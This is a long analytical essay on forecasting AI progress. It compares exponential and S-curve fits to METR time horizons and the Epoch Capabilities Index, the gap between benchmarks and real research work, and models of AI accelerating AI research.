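H₀ and ECI₀ are the horizon and score of the starting model. Suppose that model scores 150 and has a horizon of one hour. If the index rises 15 points a year, the horizon doubles every four months. Over the next three years, its successors' scores would rise linearly, to 165, 180 and 195, while their horizons would grow exponentially, to 8, 64 and 512 hours.

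The rule is approximate. Between GPT-4 and o1, the index rose 16.5 points and the 50% horizon grew tenfold, or five points per doubling of the horizon. Between o1 and GPT-5, the index rose about 3.4 points per doubling.

### One process, three shapes

Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) explain in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* how the same improvement can look very different on different scales. A long task has many steps, and the model has to get them all right. If each step fails independently with probability e, the chance of completing n steps is (1 − e)ⁿ. That chance is 50% when n is about 0.69/e, so halving the error rate doubles the horizon.

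The table uses invented numbers, with an error rate that halves every year.

| Year | Error per step | Score on 50-step tasks | 50% horizon, in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.5% | 7 |
| 1 | 5% | 8% | 14 |
| 2 | 2.5% | 28% | 27 |
| 3 | 1.25% | 53% | 55 |
| 4 | 0.63% | 73% | 111 |
| 5 | 0.31% | 86% | 221 |

The horizon grows exponentially, the score follows an S-curve, and the number of times the error has halved rises linearly. Fogelson and colleagues connect this to the scaling law. When the error is small, it is roughly proportional to the reducible loss, so exponential growth in compute cuts the error by a steady percentage each year. But under one widely used scaling law, halving the error takes about 90 times as much compute. Even if effective compute grew 50-fold a year, each halving would take over a year, far longer than METR's recent doubling times for the horizon. Either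 reasoning and agent training have produced large gains that the scaling law leaves out, or real tasks don't behave like chains of independent steps.

There is some evidence for the latter. Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) examines whether success decays at a constant rate as tasks get longer, as a radioactive substance does over time. If so, the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon. For Claude Opus 4.5, that would be about 93 minutes, but METR measured 27 minutes.

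The table also shows the problem with fitting exponentials to percentage scores. *Large language models are not improving exponentially* criticises charts in which Ethan Mollick, a Wharton School professor, did this for four benchmarks. His curve for GDPval, which compares AI's work with that of human professionals, stood at 87% on 5 March 2026 and doubled every 237 days, so it would have passed 100% around 21 April. The objection to the curves is fair, but the article's conclusion that AI itself is improving along an S-curve doesn't follow, because any score with a ceiling flattens near it even if errors keep halving at regular intervals.

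### Whether either scale is the right one

Fogelson and colleagues imagine two software engineers who use the same AI. One checks its code every few hours and wants it to be right more often, so accuracy is a sensible scale for her. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so each new model eventually helps her less than the last. The other wants to hand over the longest task she can at a tolerable error rate, so a sensible scale for her is task length, which has no upper limit.

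Hours are the more natural unit for labour because employers pay by the hour, but they lead to odd conclusions if taken literally as a measure of capability. The 50% horizon rose from 4 hours 49 minutes with Claude Opus 4.5 to 12 hours with Claude Opus 4.6, about three months later. By this measure, that gain of more than seven hours is larger than all AI progress up to Claude Opus 4.5, which few people would accept. The index avoids this result, but its even spacing comes from the logistic formula behind it.

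People have compared METR's chart to Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, and to the Keeling curve, the record of carbon dioxide in the air. Nguyen and Fithian point out that those charts plot physical quantities, while a time horizon is a statistical estimate that could change with a better method. Neither scale is more correct than the other, so the claim that progress is exponential can only be true or false for a specific quantity.

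This problem affects forecasts less. As long as the five-point rule holds, a straight line on the index and an exponential in hours predict equally capable models on the same dates. The forecast depends on whether the line on the index stays straight, flattens or bends upwards.

### Why an early S-curve looks exponential

Suppose horizons follow an S-curve that starts by doubling every four months and levels off at 160 hours, roughly a month of work. When the best model reaches 16 hours, a tenth of the ceiling, a pure exponential with the same start would have reached 17.8 hours. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, which is too wide to reveal a gap of 1.8 hours.

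The doubling time gives no better warning. On an S-curve, it equals the early doubling time divided by the fraction of the ceiling that remains. If it starts at 4 months, it lengthens to 4.4 months when the horizon is at a tenth of its ceiling and 5.3 months at a quarter. It reaches 8 months only at the inflection point, when the horizon is at half its ceiling.

| | Exponential | S-curve |
|---|---|---|
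| Now | 17.8 hours | 16 hours |
| One year later | 142 hours | 75 hours |
| Two years later | 1,138 hours | 140 hours |

The two curves would agree to within about 10% today but differ eightfold in two years. A good fit to past data is therefore weak evidence against a ceiling, unless the ceiling is so low that models would already be close to it.

### The case for a plateau

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in February 2026 that the curve might already have passed its inflection point. They fitted an S-curve to the time horizons of the 15 models in METR's original data that led the field when released, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. Their fit put the inflection point at 6 June 2025, whereas METR's own S-curve fit had put it far in the future.

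Much of the disagreement probably comes from how each group measured errors. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, so missing by a factor of two counts equally for every model. Ge and colleagues minimised squared errors in the horizon itself, which gives nearly all the weight to the latest models, from 2025. Missing GPT-5's three hours by 10% adds 20 times as much to the total squared error as predicting double GPT-4's four minutes.

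They also proposed a more detailed curve that separates a model's basic ability from what reasoning adds:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

Base and reasoning each follow an S-curve over time, with weights γ₁ and γ₂. The reasoning term is zero for models that don't reason. In the fit, base ability reaches its inflection point on 21 November 2024 and reasoning reaches its own on 6 June 2026. Because the parts multiply, a new technology can keep the total climbing after an older one has levelled off. Ge and colleagues prove that a product of evenly spaced S-curves grows exponentially at first, then at a declining rate, and flattens after the last inflection. On this view, anyone who extends METR's trend is assuming that breakthroughs as big as reasoning will keep coming.

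The simple S-curve had a mean squared error of 27, the two-part curve 204 and METR's exponential 340. These errors don't show which curve is right, because Ge and colleagues measured them on the same models they had used for fitting, their curves have more parameters than METR's, and only the simple S-curve was tuned to minimise this error. A two-part curve built from exponentials scored 2,875. METR's plain exponential is a special case of that curve, so the curve could score worse only because the fitting methods differ. Ge and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits, call continued exponential growth plausible, and say they want to show how fragile the forecasts are rather than make one.

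### How the plateau has fared since

An S-curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. Two months after its inflection, the simple curve passed close to GPT-5's horizon of about three hours, so its ceiling can't be much above six hours.

GPT-5.2 reached about six hours in December 2025, judging by Lee's remark that Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours was twice the previous record. The bottom of Claude Opus 4.6's interval, five hours, is just under the ceiling, but Claude Mythos Preview's horizon of at least 16 hours is above it. Results this close to the edge of the task set depend heavily on how METR analyses them. METR (2026) reports that correcting one modelling mistake in March cut recent horizons by up to 20%. Another error of that size would still leave Claude Mythos Preview at about 13 hours, more than double the ceiling, so the simple S-curve does not fit the results.

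The two-part curve is harder to test because it stays close to METR's original seven-month trend until July 2026 and flattens only afterwards. Both the curve and the trend were too low for early 2026. Starting from GPT-5, a seven-month doubling time gives a time horizon of six to seven hours by April, well below Claude Mythos Preview's.

For the months since July, we have to rely on the index. After June 2026, the reasoning part of the curve could at most double the horizon, and the base part, long past its halfway point, could add less than another doubling. Together they allow less than a fourfold increase, however much time passes. The index rose 11.5 points between Claude Fable 5 in June and Claude Fable 5.2 in November, which is a fivefold increase in the horizon by the five-point rule. That is evidence against a plateau in mid-2026, but it isn't decisive, because Epoch AI changed its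 method in between and nobody has checked the rule at horizons this long.

### Four curves through the same data

The failure of one S-curve doesn't show that growth is exponential. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) reanalysed METR's results with a Bayesian model in which two tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty. Moss then tried four shapes for how ability changes with release date. A straight line means exponential growth in the horizon. A quadratic bends upwards, a power law can bend either way, and a saturating curve levels off.

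All four fitted about equally well, both in predicting results left out of the fit and in matching predicted success rates to actual ones, but their forecasts for the 50% horizon differ widely.

| Shape of ability over time | One-month horizon | 125-year horizon | 95% interval for 125 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 | July 2032 | June 2031 to October 2033 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 | December 2028 to January 2033 |
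| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 | July 2028 to March 2032 |
| Saturating | almost never | almost never | |

Moss associates the 125-year threshold with the idea of a fully automated programmer used by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Moss's data stop at GPT-5.2, so including later models would move the dates. Moss also acknowledges that the intervals are too narrow, because the analysis treats METR's estimates of how long tasks take humans as exact.

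The straight line gives a doubling time of 4.3 months, with an interval of 3.7 to 5.1. The fitted power law bends upwards, which is some evidence against a gradual, power-law slowdown. It is no evidence against a ceiling, because a curve that levels off fitted as well as the others. Moss also tried a curve that reaches infinity at a definite date. The estimated date stayed close to Moss's starting assumption, so the data provided almost no information about it.

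A METR researcher replied that the organisation has results going back to 2019 and guessed that a straight line and a slightly upward-bending power law would fit the whole period best. Moss refitted the curves to all the data and again found that they fit about equally well, although a single smooth curve fit poorly around a visible kink between the older and newer models.

Moss also disputes METR's 80% horizons. Tasks of equal length vary so much in difficulty that the hard ones pull down average success, and Moss calculates that the 80% horizon for a randomly chosen task is roughly a tenth of that for a task of typical difficulty. METR's staff answered that their simpler curve already allows for most of this variation, and one of their statisticians, using a similar Bayesian model, got 80% horizons twice as long as METR's published ones. If the trend is a straight line, the predicted dates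 for reaching a 125-year horizon at 80% success differ by 20 months depending on whether the horizon is defined for a random task or a typical one. Choosing between a straight line and a quadratic changes the predicted date for 50% success by 31 months.

### When the line bent upwards

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) examines the kink in Moss's data. It fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures: the index, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, a combined score for several mathematics benchmarks, and a score for WeirdML. The curves included a single straight line, a line with one break, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, and a hyperbola that goes to infinity at a finite date.

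Epoch AI compared the curves by how well they predicted results from models not used to fit them. It fitted each curve to the early data, measured its errors over the following six months, added one more result and repeated the process. This is a stricter test than the one Ge and colleagues used, because extra parameters don't help a curve if they only improve its fit to past data.

Three of the four measures showed strong evidence that progress had sped up. A pair of straight lines fit all three best, with reasoning models starting from a higher level and then improving two to three times as fast as the others. Several upward-bending curves fit individual measures nearly as well, so Epoch AI doesn't claim to know the exact growth rate. On a log scale, a pair of straight lines for the horizon means exponential growth at one rate and then at a faster one, so a hyperbola wasn't needed to describe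 the speed-up.

WeirdML showed no speed-up. It allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning hasn't targeted. It also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which makes a change in the trend hard to detect. The three measures that did show a speed-up rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers. They aren't fully independent, since the index includes some of the same mathematics benchmarks, and they provide little evidence about work that is hard to grade.

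The timing of the break only roughly matches the release of reasoning models. OpenAI released the first two in September 2024, whereas Epoch AI's earlier analysis of the index put the break in April. Few models set records, so a five-month gap is unsurprising. Epoch AI gives o1-mini, one of the first two, a score of 136.6, which is 6.6 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released three months earlier. At the old rate of 6 points a year, that gain would have taken more than a year.

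### Whether reasoning was a one-time step

The index has risen about 14 points a year since September 2024, up from 6 points a year before that. A single boost from reasoning can't alone explain two years of faster growth, because the index would have jumped once and then returned to its earlier rate.

The faster growth could still be temporary. Reinforcement learning began as a small part of training, so companies could expand it much faster than their total compute. If it took up 1% of a training budget and grew tenfold a year relative to the rest, it would match the rest within two years. After that it could grow only about as fast as the whole budget. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post written when horizons were doubling about every 3.5 months, plots such a scenario, in which the doubling time returns to seven months by the end of 2026.

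*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a retitled version of METR's original study, suggests that training models to act as agents could explain why time horizons have grown faster since 2024. Kwa and colleagues expected this training to keep growth above the 2019–2024 trend, partly because it may lengthen horizons more cheaply than pretraining does.

The doubling time has not returned to seven months so far. The latest index record is at the top of the range that Epoch AI's trend line allows, and there are signs of a further speed-up at Anthropic. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR found the company's internal index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and attributed most of the increase to AI's help with research. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential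 RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could be read as showing one more jump, at Claude Mythos Preview, and an otherwise unchanged pace, but he thinks the unreleased models rule that out.

### Whether the horizon must outgrow any exponential

Kwa and colleagues also give a reason to expect superexponential growth that doesn't depend on the current data. If human-level AI can complete every task that expert humans can, with a success rate of at least X% however long the task takes a person, then its X% horizon is infinite. An exponentially growing horizon would be finite at any date, so if such an AI ever arrives, the horizon must have grown faster than exponentially at some point.

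The logic is sound but depends on the definition. People don't do tasks of unlimited length. A 40-year career at 2,000 hours a year is 80,000 hours, which is 12.3 doublings from 16 hours. Exponential growth would get there in about four years with a four-month doubling time, or about six and a half years at METR's long-run rate. An AI with a career-long horizon could do any project one person could finish, even though its horizon would be finite.

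To have an infinite horizon, an AI must also fix every error that would ruin the task, or make none. If one step in 1,000 has such an error and the AI fixes none of them, its 50% horizon is about 693 steps. If it fixes 99% of them, the horizon rises to about 69,300 steps, which is still finite. A chart of past horizons doesn't measure how well models recover from mistakes, so it can't be used to judge whether they are heading toward an infinite horizon.

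Steady improvement alone could produce the upward bend if very long tasks stop getting harder for AI as they get longer. A two-year project might require little ability beyond what a one-year project does. Ability rising at a constant rate would then exceed what the hardest task requires at a definite date, and the time horizon would rise faster and faster as that date approached. METR's tasks are too short to show whether this happens.

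The argument also doesn't give a date, because the date depends on how fast the doubling time shrinks. If the first doubling takes four months and each one after it is 10% shorter than the last, the horizon becomes infinite in 40 months. At 5% it takes 80 months, and at 2% nearly 17 years. METR's measurements are too noisy to distinguish 2% from 5%, or from no shrinkage at all.

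## How far benchmark gains carry over to real work

The growth curves for the index and the time horizon describe performance on tests. They help predict when human-level AI will arrive only if models improve at a similar pace on real jobs. In late 2026, OpenAI and Google published internal figures that allow a first comparison between progress on tests and progress on real work.

### Why tests are easier than jobs

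A benchmark task has to stand on its own and have an agreed way of marking the result, and whoever writes it fixes the goal before the model starts. Lee notes that tasks at work, by contrast, are often connected to other tasks, that what needs doing may be unclear, and that goals can change along the way. People may also disagree afterwards about whether the result is any good.

Automatic scoring narrows the tasks further. It restricts the format of solutions and leaves less room for value judgements, according to METR's own list of differences between its tasks and real ones, which Witkin quotes. Few of METR's tasks require a model to ration a scarce resource, whereas a researcher with limited computing time has to decide which experiments to drop.

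Developers also train models most effectively on the kind of task that benchmarks contain. Newsroom America reports that reinforcement learning is hard to apply when success is vague or slow to appear, as in choosing a new research direction. Test scores could therefore rise faster than ability at other work. METR gave this warning with its finding that progress at Anthropic has sped up. Infobae reports that the company's index measures tasks that are easy to verify and may exaggerate the real improvement.

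Another METR study, described in The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected by real developers*, measured how much automatic marking overstates models' performance. Four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into an open-source project, reviewed 296 AI-written solutions to problems from SWE-bench Verified without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. They would have rejected about half of the solutions that passed the automatic tests, some over style and others because the code didn't fix the problem.

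The maintainers approved only 68% of the human solutions that their projects had adopted, and METR scaled the models' results to that baseline. After this adjustment, the models' approval rates were still about 24 percentage points below their test scores. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of about 50 minutes based on the tests and 8 minutes based on the maintainers' decisions. This comparison is somewhat harsh, because the models couldn't revise their code after a review, as human contributors normally do.

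With a doubling every four months, a constant sixfold gap is a delay of less than a year. A widening gap would matter much more, and METR found some sign of one. The models improved 9.6 points a year more slowly when judged by maintainers than when judged by the tests, though METR considers this result statistically weaker than the rest.

### OpenAI's record of its own agents

OpenAI can observe its agents doing real work because its researchers use them every day. Its September report, *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026), uses an AI classifier to judge whether coding agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. "Researchers" includes people who build infrastructure or manage projects. The report measures a task's difficulty by the estimated time a person would need. It leaves out tasks whose outcome is uncertain, which would inflate the success rate if agents fail more often on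 work that is hard to judge.

OpenAI published a second report on 18 November, with more detail and an updated method. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* of that month gives these success rates for agents working on their own:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Human help makes a large difference to such figures. In the September report, people intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

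Success also varies widely with the kind of work. The table combines OpenAI's figures with two from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on a Russian technology site.

| Kind of work | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
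| Writing code to run finished models and serve them to users | 25% |

Success rates differ less between broader categories of work. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives August-to-October success rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

Ease of marking can't explain the whole pattern, since programs can test serving code fairly well and agents still do worst at it. Agents may struggle with this code because it has to fit into a large private system they don't know. Task length may also explain some of the spread, if answering a question usually takes less time than changing a serving system.

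With a spread this wide, the average success rate can rise even if the models don't improve. Suppose researchers delegate only monitoring, where agents succeed 79% of the time, and serving code, where they succeed 25% of the time. If monitoring grows from 10% to 40% of the tasks, overall success rises from 30% to 47%. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the gain may come from changes in what researchers choose to delegate.

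Changes in the mix of work may well have affected the average success rates in the September report. Between January and August, agents' output grew notably in technical help and in monitoring runs, the two kinds of work with the highest success rates in the table, which would tend to raise the average. But researchers also delegated more high-level work over time, which would tend to lower it. The published averages don't separate these effects from improvements in the models.

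### Naam's gap between benchmarks and work

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam uses figures from OpenAI and Google to argue that benchmark trends are badly misleading. He calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about 9 minutes at Google, which published a similar chart when it announced its Gemini Argon model. He reached the OpenAI figure after adjusting it upward to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools. At the same success rate, estimates based on the Epoch Capabilities Index give task lengths 33 times longer than the OpenAI figure and 41 times longer than the Google one. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI rapidly takes over AI research, overestimated real task lengths by a factor of more than 100.

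The first two ratios imply benchmark horizons of roughly nine and six hours, extrapolated from the five-point rule rather than measured. The longest 80% horizon on METR's chart is Claude Mythos Preview's, at four hours, which is 15 times Naam's figure for OpenAI.

Known differences in measurement could account for much of the gap. If OpenAI's time estimates assume its own experts, who may be up to ten times faster than the programmers METR timed, the gaps could shrink to factors of about three and four. METR's maintainers found a further sixfold difference between passing a test and producing acceptable code. We can't multiply the two factors, because they come from different models and tasks, but they make a 33-fold gap less surprising.

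Naam acknowledges that exponential growth quickly makes up for gaps like these. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 20 months at four months each. His case against the forecasts therefore depends on his second claim, that the gap is growing. He finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend would imply. Google's chart covers only one period, so it can't show whether the gap is growing.

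### Fast and slow growth in the same figures

We can test the claim with the four success rates in OpenAI's table. Agents succeeded 35% of the time on four-to-eight-hour tasks in October, compared with 23% on two-to-four-hour tasks in March. So the length of task they could handle at that level of success more than doubled in seven months.

METR's formula gives a more exact figure. In it, the log-odds of success, ln(p / (1 − p)), fall by β each time a task doubles in length. OpenAI's two groups of tasks differ in length by one doubling, so β is the difference between their log-odds, which was 0.69 in March and 0.46 in October. On the shorter tasks, the log-odds rose by 1.05, from −1.21 to −0.16. Dividing that rise by the two values of β gives 1.5 or 2.3 doublings of task length in seven months, or one every three to four and a half months, which is close to the recent benchmark rate.

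The slow growth Naam describes appears when we require a higher success rate. β fell between March and October, so success now declines less steeply as tasks get longer, and agents gained more on long tasks than on short ones. The next table extends the formula to three success rates, treating tasks in the two groups as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long, the geometric midpoints of their ranges.

| Success rate | Task length in March | Task length in October | Doublings |
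|---|---|---|---|
| 23% | 2.8 hours | 13.8 hours | 2.3 |
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 1.4 |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 0.4 |

These figures are calculated from four numbers, and the bottom row is the least reliable because it extrapolates from tasks of several hours down to tasks of a quarter of an hour. If October's rate on the longer tasks had been 32% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 28 minutes instead of 16, while the 50% horizon would hardly change. The match with Naam's 16 minutes may be a coincidence, since he adjusted his figure. OpenAI also reports success rates for several ranges of task length, so his estimate may not depend on a similar extrapolation.

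Impossible requests could also hold the 80% horizon down. If 15% of requests are impossible because the instructions are unclear or the agent lacks access to something, the agent needs to succeed on 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. A better model would then extend the 50% horizon much more than the 80% horizon. Naam corrects for such requests, but the estimated growth rate of the 80% horizon depends on that correction.

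OpenAI's figures therefore support a narrower claim than Naam's. Reliable delegation seems to have grown slowly, but agents' chances of completing tasks that take hours improved about as fast as one would expect from benchmarks, unless researchers had started to delegate easier work. The slow growth in reliable delegation still matters because an AI must be reliable to replace a worker.

### Work that needs judgement

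OpenAI's researchers see judgement as the agents' main weakness. According to Infobae, some said that agents lack "research taste" and produce "AI slop", meaning low-quality output that people have to review closely. TechRadar adds that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that need substantial correction. In the September report, high-level planning was still a minimal share of what agents wrote.

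Kinniment and colleagues tried to test judgement directly in METR's November 2026 evaluation. Newsroom America describes two of the tasks. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and the METR researchers who scored them did not consider any of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

These results are a better guide to the limits of today's models than any coding test, but two tasks can't establish a trend. A verdict of "not useful" also doesn't show how close a design came to being useful. If models went from hopeless designs to nearly useful ones over a year, the count of useful designs would stay at zero.

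### From success rates to time saved

Even an agent that often succeeds can waste its user's time. Suppose a task would take a person T hours, the agent succeeds with probability p, and instructing it and checking its work takes c hours. If the person has to redo every failed task from scratch, the average saving is

time saved = p × T − c

Benefits at work can lag behind test scores for years and then grow faster than the scores, because people spend time instructing an agent and checking its work whether or not it succeeds. If a task takes a person three hours, and instructing and checking takes half an hour, an agent that succeeds 23% of the time saves an average of 11 minutes. At a 46% success rate, it saves 53 minutes, so doubling the success rate increases the time saved almost fivefold. If instructing and checking takes an hour, the same improvement turns an average loss of 19 minutes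 into a gain of 23.

The best-known controlled trial found that AI slowed experienced developers down. Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast* describes how METR recruited 16 of them from major open-source projects in early 2025. The developers chose 246 items from their own to-do lists, most of them tasks of an hour or two, and estimated how long each would take. METR then randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. Relative to the estimates, tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers believed it had made them 20% more productive.

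METR checked several other explanations. The developers used AI in 84% of the recorded sessions where METR allowed it, and rarely when it didn't. They left only 13 tasks unfinished, split about evenly between the two conditions. The slowdown didn't fade as they gained experience with the tools. Enthusiasm may have played a part, since developers who said they used AI as usual lost less time than those who were experimenting or using it as much as possible, but they still didn't save any.

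The result is out of date as a measure of what AI can do, because most of the developers used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which newer models have long surpassed. The developers also worked on mature projects they knew well, where outside help is least useful. The gap between their impressions and the measured times is still a reason to be cautious about surveys in which people estimate how much AI helps them.

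METR's larger follow-up had about 40 developers and 300 completed tasks by the time of its *November 2025 progress report* (2025). Better AI made the experiment harder to run. According to METR's February 2026 report, developers kept some work out of the study because they expected AI to speed it up, which removes the tasks where AI is likely to help most. Many had also begun to run agents on several tasks at once. If a developer starts four tasks that would each take an hour by hand and finishes them all in two hours, each task takes twice as long even though the total time is halved. METR is redesigning the study and looking at alternatives, such as automated analysis of agents' records.

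OpenAI's September report offers different, weaker evidence. Experiments per researcher were at their highest since tracking began in January 2025, though researchers also had much more computing power. They were posting less in one of the main internal channels for technical help, and one team had stopped holding help sessions. Both changes fit the agents' high success at answering technical questions, but they don't show how much the agents speed up research.

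### How quickly people adopt it

Useful tools still take time to spread. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that how quickly AI affects the economy depends on how fast people and organisations can change, which is much slower than the pace of new models. Their main comparison is with the electrification of factories. Replacing a steam engine with an electric motor brought little gain, and the large gains came decades later, after owners had redesigned their buildings and working methods. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine, because testing and regulation take time.

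OpenAI is about the most favourable place for rapid adoption, since its staff build the agents and have unusual access to computing power. Even there, the median researcher made only modest use of agents at the start of 2026, but use then grew very quickly. The median researcher's daily use, valued at the prices outside customers pay, rose from over $600 in mid-August to $2,400 in October. Use still varied greatly within the company, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth a day.

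Other employers face obstacles that OpenAI doesn't. Using agents at $2,400 a day costs more than most skilled workers earn, so an ordinary company could justify it only if the agents saved a great deal of expensive labour. A hospital or bank also has to satisfy regulators and connect the agents to old software. But the price of a fixed level of AI performance has been falling fast, so cost alone is unlikely to hold adoption back for decades.

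AI Impacts' definition of human-level AI concerns feasibility, so slow adoption would not by itself delay reaching it. Slow adoption could still cause a delay indirectly, by limiting the revenue that AI companies need to keep expanding their data centres.

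## Whether AI is speeding up AI research

AI companies can use their models to develop better ones, so AI can affect the pace of progress before hospitals and banks adopt it. If this makes research faster, progress will be faster than trends from before 2026 suggest. How much faster depends on how much each improvement helps produce the next.

### The feedback loop

Researchers use a model to write code, run experiments and analyse the results. This helps them find better training methods sooner, so the next model arrives earlier or is more capable, and it then does more of the work on its own successor. Luisa Rodriguez calls this recursive self-improvement in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, an 80,000 Hours podcast episode, and notes that each round leaves less time to check that a new model is safe. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* uses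 the term only for AI that designs its successor without human help. The loop can start long before AI can do that, since an assistant that saves researchers time already speeds up work on the next model.

Two things slow AI research down. Researchers tend to find the easiest ideas first, so later ones take more work. They also need chips to test their ideas, and adding AI workers doesn't add chips.

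### When ideas get harder to find

A simple growth model describes the first obstacle:

growth rate of A = k × R / A^β

A is algorithmic efficiency, R is research effort and k is a constant. β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, doubling efficiency doubles the research needed to improve it by another 1%.

The returns parameter, r, equals 1/β. When efficiency grows at a steady rate, r is the number of times efficiency doubles each time research effort doubles. If r is 0.5, effort has to double twice to double efficiency once.

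Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. The next doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the last one, so with twice as many researchers it takes 2^(1/r) / 2 times as long. The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months.

| r | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Total, in months |
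|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 | 12 | 24 | 48 | 96 | 186 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 7.1 | 8.5 | 10.1 | 12 | 44 |
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 30 |
| 1.25 | 6 | 5.2 | 4.5 | 4.0 | 3.4 | 23 |
| 2 | 6 | 4.2 | 3 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 17 |

If r is below 1, progress continues but keeps slowing, even though AI does all the work. If r is exactly 1, progress is exponential. If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last. For r = 2, the formula reaches infinity after about 20 months, so some physical limit would have to stop progress before then.

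We could estimate r by comparing past growth in efficiency with past growth in research effort, but both are uncertain. Suppose algorithmic progress is 3× a year, or 1.58 doublings. If we measure effort by number of staff, and that doubles every year, r is 1.6. If we measure it by computing power, and that quadruples every year, as OpenAI's total did in 2024 and 2025, r is 0.8. With algorithmic progress of 10× a year, the same two measures give 3.3 and 1.7. Researchers working at the same time will also try some of the same ideas, which makes r harder to estimate.

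### When AI does only part of the research

People still direct most AI research, so a more efficient model raises research effort by less than the table assumes. Let s be the percentage by which research effort rises when efficiency rises by 1%. In the table, s is 1. The loop runs away only if its strength, r × s, exceeds 1.

A weaker loop still speeds up progress. Suppose that growth in staff and computing power alone would improve efficiency at a steady rate g₀. With feedback, the rate settles at

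g₀ / (1 − r × s)

A feedback loop with a strength of 0.2 makes progress 25% faster, a strength of 0.5 makes it twice as fast and a strength of 0.8 makes it five times as fast. AI could therefore permanently double the pace of progress without causing runaway growth. Evidence that research has sped up shows that the loop exists, but we also need to know its strength to tell whether the acceleration will continue.

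### Waiting for experiments

Scarce computing power weakens the loop, because an experiment takes as long as the chips need to run it, however quickly an agent wrote the code. If experiments take up a share w of a project's time, and AI makes everything else m times as fast, then

speed-up = 1 / (w + (1 − w) / m)

Suppose researchers spend half their time waiting for experiments. Making the other half twice as fast speeds up the project by a factor of 1.33. Making it 12 times as fast gives a factor of 1.85, and the factor can't exceed 2 however fast that half becomes.

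The feedback also weakens as AI improves. In the same example, when AI first starts to help, making the other work 1% faster speeds up the project by 0.5%. Once that work is 12 times as fast, making it another 1% faster speeds up the project by only 0.08%, because experiments take up almost all the remaining time.

Companies are easing this limit by buying more chips, and AI can help by writing faster code, stopping failing runs early and suggesting better experiments. More efficient algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs. However, if the largest gains appear only at large scale, as *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* suggests, many small experiments can't replace a few large ones.

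### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence on how much AI speeds up research comes from one company, Anthropic, which gave METR access to internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026. METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's list of the material, which included test scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and staff numbers, and records of spending on running agents. METR also interviewed about 15 key employees, although Anthropic ruled out some especially sensitive topics.

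METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate applies only to well-specified tasks. It relies heavily on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

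Anthropic's own estimates had been rising for weeks. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the technical document published with the model. Its estimate in the card for Claude Haiku 5.5 was 1.7 times. METR got a higher figure because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express lists three of them, which finished training between July and October.

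METR is confident that training compute did not cause the acceleration, because compute had not been growing any faster. It attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, but Infobae reports that this figure is very uncertain. If Anthropic's pace has doubled, AI adds about 80% to the old pace, and without AI the company would still be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before. If the pace is actually only 1.3 times the old one, AI adds about 24% at the same share.

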